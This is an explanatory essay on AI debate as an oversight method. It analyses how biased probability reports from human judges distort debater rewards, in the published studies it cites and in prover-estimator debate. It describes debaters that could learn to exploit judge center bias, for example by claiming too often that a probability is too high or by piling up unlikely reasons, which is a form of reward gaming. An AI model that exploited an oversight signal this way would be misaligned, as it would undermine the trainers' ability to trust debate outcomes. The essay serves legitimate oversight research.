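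### Confidence before and after a debate

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with skeptical views about COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. They report paying about $16 an hour for the survey that selected these judges. Each judge said whether a claim was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then questioned either two AI systems arguing for opposite answers or a single AI adviser, which defended the right answer half the time, and judged the claim again.

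The researchers measured the reports with the Brier score, on which lower is better and always saying 50 percent gets 0.25. Judges began slightly worse than that. Debate improved their average from 0.272 to 0.231, while the single adviser worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335.

Debate also raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, so part of that improvement comes from better answers rather than better-stated confidence. The debate judges were also a selected group. All 68 judges did the single-adviser sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for their thoughtful work.

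Another problem is that some judges seem to have misread the confidence scale. With two possible answers, a judge should never give the answer they have chosen less than 50 percent, yet some entered confidence of 40 or less in their own first answer. The rates that Rahman and colleagues report imply that these answers were right about 52 percent of the time, so the judges seem to have meant "I don't know" rather than "I am probably wrong". Someone who is guessing and enters 30 gets an average Brier score of 0.29, instead of the 0.25 they would get by entering 50. The misreading raises the score just as a mistaken belief would, so judges paid by Brier score would earn less because of a misunderstanding that clearer wording could prevent.

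We can't rank payment schemes by comparing these studies, because they differed in more than pay. The hourly-paid judges who competed on a leaderboard were overconfident when they reported more than 90 percent, and the judges paid $35 an hour were underconfident. But the second group could not report more than 95 percent and had trained on a calibration game. The questions and the judges' starting beliefs also differed.

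In a more recent study, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues paid human judges a bonus for naming the culprit in a detective story. This bonus gave the judges no financial reason to state their confidence accurately.

### From the judge's report to the debater's reward

A change in how judges report also changes what debaters earn, and how much depends on the formula that connects the two.

Parrish and colleagues paid the people who wrote counter-arguments according to the judges' choices. A writer defending a correct answer earned 20 cents for each judge who chose it. Because defending an incorrect answer was harder, a writer who did so earned 75 cents for each judge who chose that answer, and the same amount for each judge who abstained.

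The researchers calculated these bonuses from pilot judgments, before they encouraged judges to abstain. If they had kept the same formula afterwards, the rise in abstentions would have moved money to writers who defended wrong answers, even if those writers had become no more persuasive.

Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the log₂ of the final probability the judge gave to that debater's answer. They left out the length penalty because, with it, a debater who expected to lose would have had a reason to lose quickly.

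This formula is very sensitive to small doubts. Suppose a judge believes the right answer at 95 percent but reports 90. The debater defending it loses 0.08 points, while the opponent gains a full point because the probability on the wrong answer has doubled from 5 percent to 10. The opponent would gain the same amount by moving a judge from 50 percent to complete certainty in the wrong answer. If a trainer used this score for AI debaters, center bias among nearly certain judges would greatly increase the reward for whichever debater was defending the wrong answer. With a reward equal to the probability itself, the same misreport would change each debater's reward by only 0.05.

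Khan and colleagues had their strongest debaters write 16 or more drafts of each argument, and an AI system standing in for the judge picked the draft that made the debater's answer look most probable. Center bias would hardly affect this choice, because a judge who shades every report towards 50 percent by the same rule still ranks the drafts in the same order.

Human reports can also affect debaters indirectly if researchers use them to train an AI judge. Michael and colleagues suggest training such a judge to predict either the correct answers or the probabilities that people state. A judge trained to predict stated probabilities would reproduce any distortion in them.

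### The last round of prover-estimator debate

The protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which they revised in July 2026, has a more delicate link between judgment and reward. Once one AI system, the prover, has split up a claim and another, the estimator, has given each subclaim a probability, the prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too low, too high or about right. After several such steps, a person answers the final question. The prover then earns

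a × (O − p̂),

and the estimator loses the same amount. Here p̂ is the estimator's probability, and a is 1 if the prover called it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. O is the human judgment, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

A yes or no is enough for the formula if the judge can check the final question directly, but some judges will remain unsure. Suppose a judge is 80 percent sure that the subclaim is true and answers yes. The formula counts that yes as 100 percent, so if the estimator said 90 percent, a prover who rightly calls that too high loses 0.10.

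A trainer might therefore want to replace O with the judge's stated probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not do this, and their proofs do not cover it, but an example shows how much would then depend on honest reporting. In the experiment by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, participants reported a known 80 percent chance as about 71 percent on average, and the last column of the table uses that figure.

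| Estimator's probability | Prover's correct claim | Reward if the judge answers yes | Reward if the judge reports 80% | Reward if the judge reports 71% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Too low | +0.25 | +0.05 | −0.04 |
| 90% | Too high | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.19 |

In the first row, center bias turns a correct prover's gain into a loss. This happens whenever the estimator's probability falls between what the judge believes and what the judge reports. In the second row, the bias nearly doubles the reward. So for claims that judges think likely, a prover would learn to claim too often that the probability is too high.

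The reward is proportional to the report, so only the average report matters. If some judges say 80 percent and others say 50, and the average is 71, the effect is the same as if every judge said 71.

Over many debates, the estimator would adapt. Its loss is lowest when it predicts what judges will report, so it would learn to assign 71 percent to subclaims that judges believe are 80 percent likely to be true. The prover could then no longer gain from the gap, and the rewards in the last round would look normal. But the estimator's own probabilities, which the protocol uses to assess the larger claim, would now be biased.

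The last round also matters more than the others. Each round counts for 1/ρ as much as the one after it, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. If each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, for which ρ is 4 if two thirds of the studies do. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be right, ρ is 10.

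Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a sufficiently stable argument can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument is divided. With ρ = 4 and two divisions, this is 1/64, or about 0.016. Shading a final report from 80 percent to 71 percent changes that round's reward by 0.09, more than five times as much. They suggest that a trainer could tell from the prover's average earnings whether training had worked. Shaded reports in the last round could make those earnings misleading.

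### When small distortions change the answer

If a judge shades the reported probabilities of two debated answers in the same way, the shading can't change which answer wins. A judge who thinks one answer is 80 percent likely to be right and the other 20 percent might report 71 and 29, but the first answer still wins. A trainer who rewards only the winning debater can therefore ignore this kind of bias. Shading that favors one side, which an outside bonus can cause, may still reverse the result.

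Misreporting distorts the conclusions of long arguments much more. In the earlier example of ten independent subclaims, each believed at 95 percent, reporting 90 percent each time lowers the apparent probability of the conclusion from 60 percent to 35 percent. Shading a report from 95 to 90 percent is realistic, because it is almost exactly what theory predicts for the earlier judge, who values a coin toss for $10 at $3.80, when the trainer pays up to $10 by the quadratic rule.

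Shaded reports could reverse the answer that the prover learns to give in prover-estimator debate. The prover first labels the main claim true or false. The protocol then draws "true" or "false" at random, using the estimator's probability for the claim, and rewards the prover if the draw matches its answer. If the estimator gives the main claim 60 percent, the prover does better by answering "true". But if the estimator has learned from shaded reports to give each subclaim 90 percent, it has to give the main claim 35 percent to be consistent, and the prover does better by answering "false". This can happen even though every judge reported that their subclaim was very likely true and no report was off by more than five points.

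Caps on reported probabilities compound in the same way. Khan and colleagues capped reports at 95 percent, which did little harm when judges chose between two answers, but that cap would be too low for the subclaims of a long argument.

Shading does less damage when the subclaims are either all true or all false. If all ten depend on one shared assumption, the conclusion is as likely as any one of them, and shading lowers its estimated probability only from 95 percent to 90.

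Center bias can also make a weak case look strong. Suppose a debater offers ten independent reasons, any one of which would be enough to establish the conclusion, and the judge thinks each has a 5 percent chance of being right. The conclusion is then 40 percent likely. If the judge reports 10 percent for each reason, the conclusion appears 65 percent likely. Debaters trained on such reports would learn to offer many unlikely reasons and to avoid careful arguments with many steps.
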